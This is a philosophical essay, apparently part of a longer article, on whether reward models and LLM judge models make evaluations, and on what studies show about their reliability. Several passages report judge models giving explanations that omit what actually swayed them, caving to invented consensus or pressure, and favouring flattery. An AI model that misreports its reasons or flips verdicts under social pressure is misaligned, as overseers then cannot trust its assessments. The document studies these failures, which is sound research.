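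Löhr's example is a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning after a customer buys it. If she orders chocolate through Alexa and socks arrive, Amazon owes her an apology, and Alexa is only a proxy. But suppose she tells Alexa to switch on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and remind her that the product is still learning. Löhr concludes that her complaint is properly about Alexa, not Amazon, although Alexa doesn't seem able to answer for anything. On his view, we must then either extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they do not speak. He prefers to extend it, and says that denying that they speak would leave us without words for what they do.

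This may excuse Amazon too easily. A company that sells a device for controlling ovens, knowing that the device will make mistakes while it learns, has chosen to expose its customers to those mistakes, and it could owe them an explanation even when the product works as advertised. Our habit of describing machines as if they speak doesn't prove much either. People say that a fuel gauge "says" the tank is empty without trying to hold the gauge responsible.

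Löhr's argument doesn't transfer easily to reward models, because it depends on a product that keeps learning from its user after the seller has lost control of it. A developer can freeze a reward model, test it repeatedly, and discard it before it affects anyone. The argument also requires a listener to whom somebody owes the truth. The writer can complain that the chatbot misjudged her story, but she has never seen the reward model's score of 1.3, and no one addressed it to her. If there is a gap, it arises when the chatbot replies to her. Engineers also have words for a reward model's outputs, such as "score", "prediction" and "error", so we can deny that it speaks and still describe what it does.

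### Make-believe and halfway assertion

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but wants to explain how people still learn from them. He suggests that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. Such games can teach us about the real world. A person who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can treat "Ouagadougou" as an answer and learn from it without being deluded about Siri.

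An engineer who says that a reward model "likes" long answers is imagining a reader with tastes to convey that scores tend to rise with length. She could also state that fact without the fiction. Make-believe explains the talk about liking, but the score itself is a measurement, and we don't need to imagine a character to understand it.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory recognises no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that a chatbot is a better prop. They propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. A toddler who says "Zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may only partly understand the words and the rules. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from a toddler's.

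Williams and Bayne support this partly with experiments on what happens inside language models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and the reverse. Other researchers found internal states that seem to stand for a task, such as translating into Spanish, and that can start or interrupt it. Williams and Bayne think these patterns and states are somewhat like beliefs and intentions. They grant that models are still unreliable at reasoning about people's minds, but they don't think proto-assertion requires much of this ability.

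Green and Michel doubt that it makes sense to perform a speech act to some degree, since one either promises or doesn't. Sambrotta objects that a toddler partly grasps the norms of reasoning, while a language model responds to a different sort of norm, about which words tend to occur together. The experiments count somewhat against Sambrotta, because a state that tracks truth and affects what a model later produces is more than a record of which words occur together. But they don't show that anyone can hold the model to a commitment.

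A reward model is an odd candidate for proto-assertion. Developers usually build it from a language model, so it may well contain the same belief-like states as a chatbot, including some that track whether the story's ending rests on a coincidence. But it behaves more like the self-calibrating thermometer. Williams and Bayne deny that the thermometer is even a proto-asserter, because it can't explain or defend its readings, doesn't switch between modes, and has no abstract belief-like states. A conventional reward model can't explain or defend its scores and doesn't switch between modes either, though it may have abstract belief-like states. If its scores are proto-assertions at all, they are at the very bottom of the scale.

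### How a reward model fares under each theory of evaluation

All these arguments concern commitment as a status. A reward model might still hold an evaluation as an attitude, and whether it does depends on which theory of evaluation is right. The table applies each theory's requirements to a conventional reward model that scores A above B.

| Theory | Does the reward model meet its demands? | What the answer turns on |
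|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | Possibly | Whether it has a belief-like state about which answer is better, and whether grounds can change it |
| Ayer's emotivism | Apparently not | Whether it has feelings |
| Stevenson's emotivism | Apparently not | Whether it has an interest in A, since its scores do influence others |
| Gibbard's expressivism | No, taken by itself | Whether we count the chatbot it trains as part of the same system |
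| Hare's prescriptivism | Only in part | Whether it applies a standard to similar cases, and whether that standard guides any choices of its own |
| Hybrid views | Apparently not | Whether it approves of anything, even if it has the right beliefs |
| Indexical Relativism about taste | Possibly | Whether a taste is more than a stable tendency to rank |

Cognitivism is the most promising theory for someone who thinks that reward models evaluate. But a belief about which answer annotators would choose is not obviously a belief about which answer is better. Dispositional theories of value narrow this gap. If the better answer is just the one that well-informed, calm people would favour, then a model that accurately predicted those people's choices would be tracking which answer is better, and its predictions would count as evaluations. However, most reward models learn from ordinary annotators,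 many of them hurried, and Stevenson would say that even a perfect forecast of informed opinion does not settle which answer is good.

Expressivists will look for a state that works like a feeling or a plan. A reward model on its own never has to choose what to say to the writer, so it is hard to see what it could be planning. The chatbot does produce replies, and training on the scores changes which ones it tends to give. One could therefore treat the reward model and the chatbot as a single system with something like a plan to give answers like A. The evaluation would then belong to the pair, which developers usually separate before release. The developer decides whether to train on the scores, so a reward model also seems not to fit Ayars's view, on which judging what others should do is deciding for them.

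Hare's test gives a mixed result. A frozen network gives identical inputs the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences, so it will never rate one of two identical answers to the same question good and the other bad. A kitchen scale treats identical bags of flour just as consistently, so this is little evidence of judgment. Hare also expected a standard to treat cases alike if they are alike in every relevant respect, and only experiments can show whether a particular reward model's scores do this. Even if they do, somebody who commends A accepts a prescription about what to choose, and a reward model makes no choices that a prescription could guide.

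A reward model has taste if taste is just a stable tendency to rank some things above others. The taste is even its own in a sense, because no annotator ranked the answers B, A, C, as the model does. But if taste requires enjoying things or being bored by them, there is no sign that a reward model has any.

On any of the theories, a conventional reward model can't easily reason from its evaluations. A developer can add the earlier conditional, "If answer A is better than answer B, the developer should train the chatbot towards answers like A," to the model's prompt, but the model will only output another score, which is neither the conclusion nor a retraction of a premise. The network may carry out something like an inference while computing the score, but the score enters an argument only when a person or another system uses it as a premise.

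Passing one of these tests would not give the reward model any obligations either. Even if cognitivism is true and the network contains a belief that A is better, the model is still like the friend who thought the short story weak and kept quiet.

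## Judge models that give reasons

A judge model writes out a comparison before it gives a verdict, so it has said something it could be asked to defend, unlike the friend who thinks a story is weak and keeps quiet. Its statements look like the reasons that someone with discursive responsibility owes a challenger. But those reasons may not have led the model to its verdict. Even if they did, the model might be unable to defend the verdict when someone objects, or to withdraw it on good grounds.

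### From a prompt to a verdict

A judge model is often an ordinary language model with a special prompt. The prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) is typical. It contains a user's question and two answers, and tells the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions better. It lists factors to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and warns against favouring an answer for its position or length. The model must write a short explanation and then end with A, B or C (for a tie) in square brackets, so that a program can find the verdict.

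A judge model given the short story and the two answers might write that A answers the writer's question and supports its view with two faults in the story, the coincidence and the similar voices. Before choosing A, it might add that B is warm but mentions nothing specific and could lead her to submit the story to a magazine too early.

A score of 1.3 contains none of this. A reader can check the comparison against the story, and may find that the characters don't talk alike. The comparison also implies a standard, since a judge that criticizes B for being vague should also criticize an equally vague reply to another writer. The judge can express doubt, for example by noting that some magazine editors like coincidences. If the prompt includes the developer's rule about training towards better answers, the judge can also write out the conclusion that follows, which a conventional reward model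 cannot do.

### Training a model to reason before it judges

Developers can also train a model specifically for this work. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes models that write a long chain of reasoning about two answers and then name the better one, with no ties allowed. The researchers had no examples of good reasoning to train on. They gave the model a reward of +1 if it picked the answer marked as correct and −1 if it did not, regardless of the reasoning it wrote. Training on about 420,000 pairs strengthened whatever kinds of reasoning tended to lead to the marked answer. The marks came from existing preference data, from GPT-4o's labels, or from a program that checked answers to questions with known solutions.

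Such a model compares only two answers at a time, so the researchers use tournaments to compare more than two. In a knockout, the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round. If they need a reward for every answer, they run many comparisons and convert the wins and losses into ratings, as chess federations do for players.

To find out whether the reasoning helped, the researchers trained other models on the same data to give a verdict immediately. On a standard test, the larger reasoning model chose correctly in 98.3% of comparisons involving mathematics and code-like reasoning problems, against 90.9% for the matching model that gave its verdict immediately. It did worse on ordinary conversations, with 94.7% against 96.1%, and on harder ones, with 81.1% against 85.1%. Writing reasons first therefore seems to help most where a judge can work out the answer. The short story is more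 like the conversations, where writing reasons did not make the larger model's verdicts more accurate.

### Right verdicts with faulty reasons

A reward that depends only on the verdict leaves the reasons unsupervised. This does little harm in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number, but a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judge models make the same choice as people but give a faulty critique. They used comparisons from HelpSteer3, in which people had explained their choices, and checked whether each model's critique made the same points as the human one. Among the verdicts that matched the human choice, the critique was faulty in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model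 trained as a judge. In one of the paper's examples, a judge correctly prefers one account of the French Revolution for its structure, and its critique describes both accounts as factually correct. The human critic preferred that account because the other one contained historical errors.

These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. A critique can be sound without making the same points as a particular person, and a judge might prefer answer A for its dialogue when the human critic cared only about the ending. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the matching, and on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled themselves, its results agreed with theirs 80% to 94% of the time, depending on how they measured similarity. Still, a judge that calls a false account correct has made a claim it could not defend, even when its verdict is correct.

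Wang and colleagues address this by adding a bonus to the reward when the verdict is right and the critique's main points match a person's. For a small model, this raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 71% to 74%. The critiques also became more pointed, using "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. This makes readers more likely to find good reasons in the critiques, but it doesn't establish that the model reached its verdict because of those reasons, since a model could learn to predict the human choice and the human explanation separately.

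A model can easily produce reasons, even for both sides of a question. *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes two explanations, one assuming that an answer is correct and the other assuming that it is not. A second model reads each explanation and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and the higher estimate becomes the reward. Neither explanation should be taken as the first model's own opinion, because each starts from an assumed verdict.

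### Whether the verdict depends on the reasons

The most direct test is to change a reason and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a developer replaces "the ending depends on a coincidence" with "an early scene prepares for the ending" in the judge's comparison of A and B, then has the model continue from there. If the verdict changes to B, the criticism of the ending mattered. If it doesn't, the criticism may have had no effect, or the point about the characters' voices may have been enough by itself.

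*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies this idea to individual reasoning steps. It slightly changes the numbers in a step, prompts the model for an answer at that point, and calls the step "decorative" if the change has little effect. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits larger structures that a model produces before its answer, including a completed rubric from which it must calculate a score. The models' answers usually agreed with these structures before the edits but agreed less afterward, especially when the edit was a correction rather than a counterfactual change. A judge might therefore give the score that its completed rubric implies, but fail to change the score when somebody corrects the rubric.

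Other experiments suggest that reasoning does affect verdicts. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) studies a judge that reasons in compressed internal states instead of words. For 398 pairs, the researchers changed the criterion in the prompt to favour a particular answer, and the judge's preference moved strongly towards that answer. They then restored the original criterion but kept the reasoning produced under the altered one. The preference still moved by an average of 2.75 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn an even chance into about 94%, so the reasoning must have caused much of the effect. But nobody can read these compressed states, so the result is only indirect evidence that other judges' written reasons affect their verdicts.

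In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared the verdicts judges gave before and after writing out their reasoning. In 924 comparisons where a judge did not begin with a verdict, they forced it to give one immediately. 90% of these verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, compared with 48% when the judge wrote first. Writing first evidently made the verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, though a judge that still reverses nearly half the time is hardly deciding on the merits. Some judges also began with the letter of one answer but chose the other after reasoning, in up to 5.5% of pairs.

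A judge's reasons may also leave out something that influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models 100 pairs of creative texts, labelling one text in each pair as from 1950 and the other as from 2025. Swapping the labels changed the share of verdicts for the first text by 9 to 71 percentage points, always in favour of the text labelled 2025. Four of the six models never mentioned the dates in their explanations, and the other two did so in 1% and 5% of cases. On factual questions, two models mentioned the dates about half the time and were still swayed by them. Being swayed is less damning there, because a recent explanation of a scientific topic may well be more accurate, whereas being new doesn't make a story better. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old.

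Such an omission doesn't necessarily make the stated reasons false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning every hint that affected it. It adds that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer. An editor who reads a famous author's manuscript more generously may sincerely praise its dialogue, and the dialogue may be part of why she accepts it. Her reasons are then incomplete, though not invented. But an unknown contributor with an equally good story could object that she left out the deciding reason, which was the author's fame.

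Sometimes a judge's stated reasons do not support its verdict, even if they are all true. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that assess evidence for and against a claim and may return a verdict that takes neither side. In one condition, each judge first listed the evidence on both sides. When a judge took a side despite mixed evidence, it had usually listed the opposing evidence, although two open-weight judges did so in only 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases. A judge could also note that A is more candid and B is kinder, then choose A without explaining why candour matters more to this writer. Choosing A might be reasonable, but the explanation would lack the one step that an opponent is likely to dispute.

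Developers can make such gaps less likely by having the judge write its reasons before it states any preference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries under true labels, false labels and meaningless badges. Both the rankings and the explanations shifted towards the labels. In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages. The system then locks the notes, and the judge has to score the summaries from the notes alone. This made the judges markedly steadier. A judge could still slant its notes, but a reader would know which notes to check.

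### Changing a verdict and giving way

A judge model, like a chatbot, can defend its choice of A or take it back if a supervisor tells it that an early scene prepares for the story's ending. The harder question is whether it withdraws the verdicts it should and keeps the rest.

Withdrawing a verdict is warranted if the challenge gives a reason relevant to the two answers, the text supports that reason, and the verdict depends on the point it refutes. The judge would have to look for the early scene, drop its criticism of the ending if it found one, and then decide whether the similar voices alone made the story unready. A judge is merely giving way if it switches to B because somebody sounds sure, or because of a scene that isn't in the story.

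In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested whether nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, would change their verdicts when challenged. The models judged questions such as whether a text was toxic or machine-written. After each verdict, the researchers repeated a challenge for up to ten turns. In the most demanding version, another language model wrote a new argument each time. The table gives the share of verdicts that had changed. On the five-point scale, a change means a move of at least two points.

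| Challenge | Yes-or-no verdicts, first turn | Yes-or-no verdicts, tenth turn | Five-point ratings, first turn | Five-point ratings, tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A claim of expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| An invented consensus of reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
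| Arguments from another model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

When nobody challenged the verdicts, trivial changes such as adding random characters to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of them, depending on the model, so the judges were not choosing at random. But the claim that three independent reviewers disagreed affected their verdicts more than a counterargument did, even though it gave no reason. Disagreement among competent people is some evidence. A junior editor who learned that three senior colleagues preferred B should reconsider, but she would want to know their reasons, and she could check whether the claim was true.

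The researchers chose borderline items, which inflated most of these rates. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the rates were 5 to 13 points lower for everything except the adaptive arguments. The researchers did not test people under the same pressure, so the figures don't show that models give way more easily than human annotators would.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, ran a similar experiment with two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the answer the judge had rejected changed 49% of verdicts, and challenges that appealed to outside experts changed 74%. The new explanations had little in common with the old ones. If a judge had found a mistake, we would expect its new explanation to mention the point it was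 dropping, so these explanations look more like new arguments for the other answer than corrections.

Of the reversals that could be checked, 64% moved away from the answer people preferred. This doesn't show that pressure drives judges towards error, because 68% of the original verdicts had been right, so even random reversals would mostly have done harm. The judges reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones, so they were slightly better than chance at picking which verdicts to change. The same caution applies to *Jagged Judges*, where 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure were for the worse.

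Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which the challenge favoured one answer regardless of the judge's choice, so it often supported the judge's own verdict. This time 19% of verdicts changed, but the judges chose the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request, so about half of the changes went against the challenger's advice. A judge that drops A after being told that A is better seems to be reacting to the challenge itself, since the advice did not persuade it.

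*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) offers a way to tell persuasion from compliance. It presents the second of two conflicting answers either as a user's rebuttal of the first or beside it for comparison. If a model concedes to the rebuttal but prefers its original answer when it sees the same two texts side by side, the rebuttal's content can't explain the concession.

*Aligning to Illusions* includes a related test of fifteen judge models. After each verdict, the experimenter congratulated the model on choosing the answer it had rejected. Nine models almost always objected, while six accepted the false report in between 4% and 33% of trials. Written reasons helped some models notice the error. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 1.5% of the time when its first reply included reasons, and 52% of the time when the reply contained only a letter. But when the experimenter reported the choice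 correctly and pressed the model to change it, the median rate of giving in was 91%. Written reasons can therefore help a model identify which answer it chose without making it keep that answer under pressure.

Judges do better when a challenge gives them a specific task. In *EnGRICH*, a second model compares a judge's critique with a fixed list of points and reports which ones are missing. The judge checks these against the original answers and writes a revised critique and verdict, without being told which answer is right. Dutta and Moharir recommend a similar procedure, in which a judge must identify a substantive error before changing its preference. For the short story, the judge would have to quote the early scene before withdrawing its criticism of the ending. Both procedures make it easier to recognise a warranted withdrawal, but the people who designed them, not the judge, impose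 the rule that reasons must come first.

### Labelling by a written constitution

When a judge model labels answers for Constitutional AI, "A is better" means "A fits the company's principle better", much as an annotator making a detached judgment means that A fits the guidelines better. The typical prompt in *TrustJudge* also supplies the criteria, even though it tells the judge to be objective. Someone who reads the judge's praise of A without the prompt could easily mistake it for the judge's own opinion.

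*Judging in Latent Space* provides evidence that supports this reading. Rewriting the criterion shifted the judge's preference, as new guidelines would shift a detached annotator's labels.

The comparison with a detached speaker is imperfect, however. Raz's Catholic friend sets aside his own religious views to answer a question about Rabbinical law. A judge model may have no evaluation to set aside, in which case it applies the standard without endorsing it. Or it may have tendencies that it fails to set aside. *Jagged Judges* cites recent work in which models' own values shaped their answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. If training has made a judge partial to gentle criticism, it may read a principle about honesty more leniently than intended and cite only the principle as its reason.

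Principles, like annotators' guidelines, don't settle every case, so the judge's choice of A may depend on a ranking of honesty and kindness that the constitution's writers never specified. It seems better to say that the writers delegated this choice without deciding it than to call it the judge's own evaluation, even though the ranking came from nobody else. A human annotator who fills such a gap can be asked to justify her ranking and apply it next time, whereas a judge model may justify its ranking and then, after a little pressure, justify the opposite one just as fluently. The writers are answerable for the principle and for leaving the gap to a model, and they can't defend a verdict for B merely by pointing out that the constitution mentions kindness.

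The people responsible for a judge model's principles also cannot share the blame for a bad one with the model. An annotator who followed a guideline to hide a medicine's side effects could be criticised for not refusing. A judge model might also refuse if its training had made that likely, but if it followed the guideline, the right response would be to fix the model rather than blame it.

### People rationalise too

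A defender of judge models can reply that human reasons are no more reliable. *Aligning to Illusions* recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments also tend to be quick reactions, which people justify with reasoning afterwards.

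This reply refutes the argument that a judge model can't be committed because its reasons didn't produce its verdict. A shopper who says her stockings are well knit has to defend that claim, whatever caused her to choose the pair on the right.

But the reply doesn't show that a judge model is committed in the way the shopper is. If the shop assistant shows her that all four pairs are the same, she has to give up her claim, and she will look foolish if she repeats it. What people say in defence of a choice can also affect their later decisions, where others can hold them to what they said. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that people who failed to notice that an experimenter had switched their preferred face went on to favour the switched one in later choices, and that similar tricks with political opinions shifted how people intended to vote.

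A judge model normally starts each comparison with no record of earlier ones. Even if it withdraws its criticism of the ending for the right reason, it is likely to repeat the criticism when the developer runs the original prompt again, just as a reward model would give its old score again.

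## Testing whether a model's evaluations hold steady

A developer can save a judge model's verdicts or a reward model's scores and check whether they are consistent with one another. If either model held the view that answer A is better than answer B, as a critic might, we would expect its outputs to be somewhat steady. The table lists four such expectations and a test for each.

| What we would expect | A test with the short story | Measure |
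|---|---|---|
| The verdict survives a change of wording or order | Ask "Is my story ready to submit?", then "Can I send this story out yet?", and swap A and B | Share of verdicts that flip |
| The verdicts do not form a cycle | Compare A with B, B with C, and C with A | Share of triples in which each answer wins once |
| Like cases get like verdicts | Change the writer's name and nothing else | How often the verdict changes |
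| Only relevant features matter | Pad B with empty sentences | How often the padded version beats the original, compared with people's choices |

### Rewording the question

A conventional reward model scores each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers can't affect its scores. Judge models receive both answers at once, and Villuri and colleagues found that swapping the order reverses many of these models' verdicts.

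Rewording is a fairer test for reward models. *reWordBench* (2025) starts from RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer counts as better, and alters the text in ways meant to preserve the meaning or at least the ranking. The best models on the original benchmark all proved brittle. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the same test, describes large drops in accuracy after even minor edits. Some of these drops may be justified, because language models wrote the paraphrases, with no guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. A careful critic might also change her verdict if a paraphrase turned "ready to submit" into "worth submitting".

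*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests this in models that watch a recorded attempt at a task and score it against an instruction. It keeps the recording the same and rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. Many general-purpose models changed their judgments considerably, and greater size alone did not fix this. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much steadier. The study also found that steadiness and accuracy don't always go together. A model can be right on average and still change its judgment between equivalent instructions, or it can ignore the wording and be wrong in the same way every time.

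A reward model could pass all these tests by ignoring the prompt, but it would fail the test in *RMGAP* (2026). *RMGAP* takes four answers in different styles and writes a request that suits each one, along with two paraphrases of each request. For example, a terse definition of "armed robbery" suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A good model has to change its ranking of the answers when the request changes, but keep it when the request is only reworded. The same combination is needed in the short story example, since a critic who recommends A to an adult might recommend B to a nervous ten-year-old.

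### Verdicts that go round in a circle

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should not prefer C to A, which would complete a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences about long answers, includes this test for judge models. It counts only triples in which the first two verdicts form a chain, because the others can't produce a cycle. GPT-4o's cycle rate was 4.7%, Llama-4's was 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's was 15.3%. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in half of the triples counted, so all three judges were more consistent than chance.

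A judge that is consistent on average can still be very inconsistent on particular documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four older judges, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and found cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples. Yet between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On the worst document, one judge produced cycles in 30.4% of triples, more than the 25% expected from random choices. The difficult documents were typically those where the competing texts differed only slightly in quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews similar findings and adds that weaker judges produce more cycles.

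A cycle in preferences may come from random errors, or the judge may have a reason for each choice. For example, a judge might prefer A to B for candour, B to C for accuracy and C to A for warmth. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which filters out cycles before training, acknowledges that cycles can be legitimate when answers excel in different ways, but its method assumes that most are noise.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If a single ranking with random slips produced these choices, the model should pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because A and C are further apart than A and B or B and C. The researchers measured how far the models fell short of this. For each of four tasks,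 each model compared every pair in a set of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. Two tasks had correct answers (which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life). In the other two, the models chose which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit.

The shortfalls were too large to be random errors around a single ranking, even when the researchers looked at each wording and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and his co-authors suggest that a model's choices mix several rankings, each internally consistent. The three equal groups of annotators who ranked A, B and C differently produced a cycle in the same way.

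By the researchers' measure, one ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required the equivalent of 4.9 rankings and human respondents' answers required 2.6. Needing several rankings can reflect several kinds of confusion rather than competing moral outlooks. OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also required 4.9, even though cities have only one correct order by population and no values are at stake. The researchers also mention other sources of cycles, such as errors that are correlated across comparisons, but did not test those against their explanation.

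If a judge did mix a ranking based on candour with one based on kindness, each verdict could still follow a coherent standard. The judge would be like a magazine that sends each manuscript to whichever of two editors is free. Either editor could give a writer a principled reply, but the magazine would have no single view of her story.

The cycle test is useless for a conventional reward model, because its scores always form a consistent order. The model would pass even if training had left it with random scores.

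### Changing who is involved

Hare's demand that like cases get like verdicts is harder to test, because somebody has to decide which cases are alike. Studies of stereotypes offer clear examples. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions such as who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. Swapping the two men's religions should not change that answer, but adding that the Christian confessed should.

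Yang treated the option with the highest score as each model's answer. Beaver never chose "unknown", while Pythia 1B strongly favoured it. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about certain other groups. On a second test, which pairs a person with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an absurd description, two models favoured the stereotype and several barely distinguished between the three. A model that always answered "unknown" would treat every group alike but be wrong whenever someone had confessed, so treating groups alike doesn't guarantee good judgment either.

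Yang mainly asked whose opinions the models reward. She gave them 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned each model's scores for the possible replies into percentages, and compared these with the percentages of people in each of 60 social groups who gave each reply. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar for most models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education most closely.

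This doesn't mean that the models hold those people's opinions. The method converts gaps between scores into shares of opinion, so a model with small gaps will produce nearly even shares, which look like those of a divided public whichever answer it scores highest. That might explain part of the large difference between models on a second dataset, PRISM, where their match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are also old, since Yang collected most of the data in 2024.

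Yang then added descriptions to the prompt, such as an instruction to answer as if the respondent were female. The effects were statistically detectable but very small, and most models matched the target groups no better than before. Steadiness is a fault here, because anyone who is asked what a particular group would say should give different answers for different groups, as a detached speaker does when she moves from one religion's rules to another's.

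### Features that ought not to matter

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested relevance more directly, using the features of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate it, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had the marks of machine rewriting. For example, a plain answer about exercise mentioned healthy blood pressure, where the jargon-filled version had "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers used the majority choice as the human judgment.

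The study tested four reward models trained on the same public data and three judge models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It measured how often each model favoured the exaggerated version and how often the model disagreed with the human majority. Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed on more than half.

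The two measures can give different impressions of how biased a model is. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Reward models and people each chose the flattering version roughly half the time, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if their choices were unrelated. The judge models were more susceptible to flattery, choosing it about 75% to 85% of the time.

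The labels may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Annotators may have had other reasons for these choices, but a reward model can still learn to reward the feature itself. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. A slight tendency among annotators can thus become a much stronger one in the reward model's scores, and the annotators would not necessarily endorse it.

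Retraining the reward models on examples in which the exaggerated version is the rejected response reduced their overall disagreement with people to 32.5%. It helped most with vagueness and jargon, but disagreement about flattery rose to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen flattery slightly less often than people did and retraining overcorrected them.

Whether a feature is relevant is an evaluative question. An annotator who wants the writer to feel encouraged would count warmth as a merit of answer B, while one who cares only about candour would call it fluff. Bharadwaj and colleagues settle such questions by majority vote, which is reasonable for finding out whether models agree with people. But a majority vote can't show that the people were right, and with three votes per pair, some majorities would probably change if other people voted.

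The difficulty remains even when a model's scores are labelled. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, produces 19 scores with names such as "helpfulness" and "verbosity" before combining them into a total. An informal audit, submitted to a forum but rejected by its automatic filter, checked whether each score was higher for the answer that people had chosen. Only one of the 19 passed on 800 pairs from an early Anthropic dataset, but 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs built from HelpSteer2. These figures deserve little weight because the audit used the first 800 Anthropic pairs instead of a random sample, and annotators had judged some pairs in that dataset for harmlessness, in which case they may well have rejected the more helpful answer.

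The audit is still useful as a warning about test design, because a score can accurately measure the attribute it is named for and still be a poor guide to which answer is better. ArmoRM's verbosity score favoured the chosen answer in only 39% of the Anthropic pairs, but it identified the wordier answer 95% of the time when the pairs differed mainly in verbosity. The low figure may mean only that people preferred shorter answers.

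### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

Most tests use examples that researchers thought of in advance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead tests every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Ten leading open reward models, including ArmoRM, each scored about 128,000 or 256,000 replies, depending on the size of their vocabulary.

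Two models from the same developer scored words very differently. The first gave forms of "love" and "wonder" some of its highest scores, and slurs and words for violence its lowest. The second scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that training data mention minority groups disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers, and that the models learned to penalise the words themselves. If so, the low score reflects the kinds of training answers that contained the word, which are irrelevant to the question.

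More common words also tended to score higher. For the question about the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, although a word's frequency in English has no bearing on whether it names something terrible.

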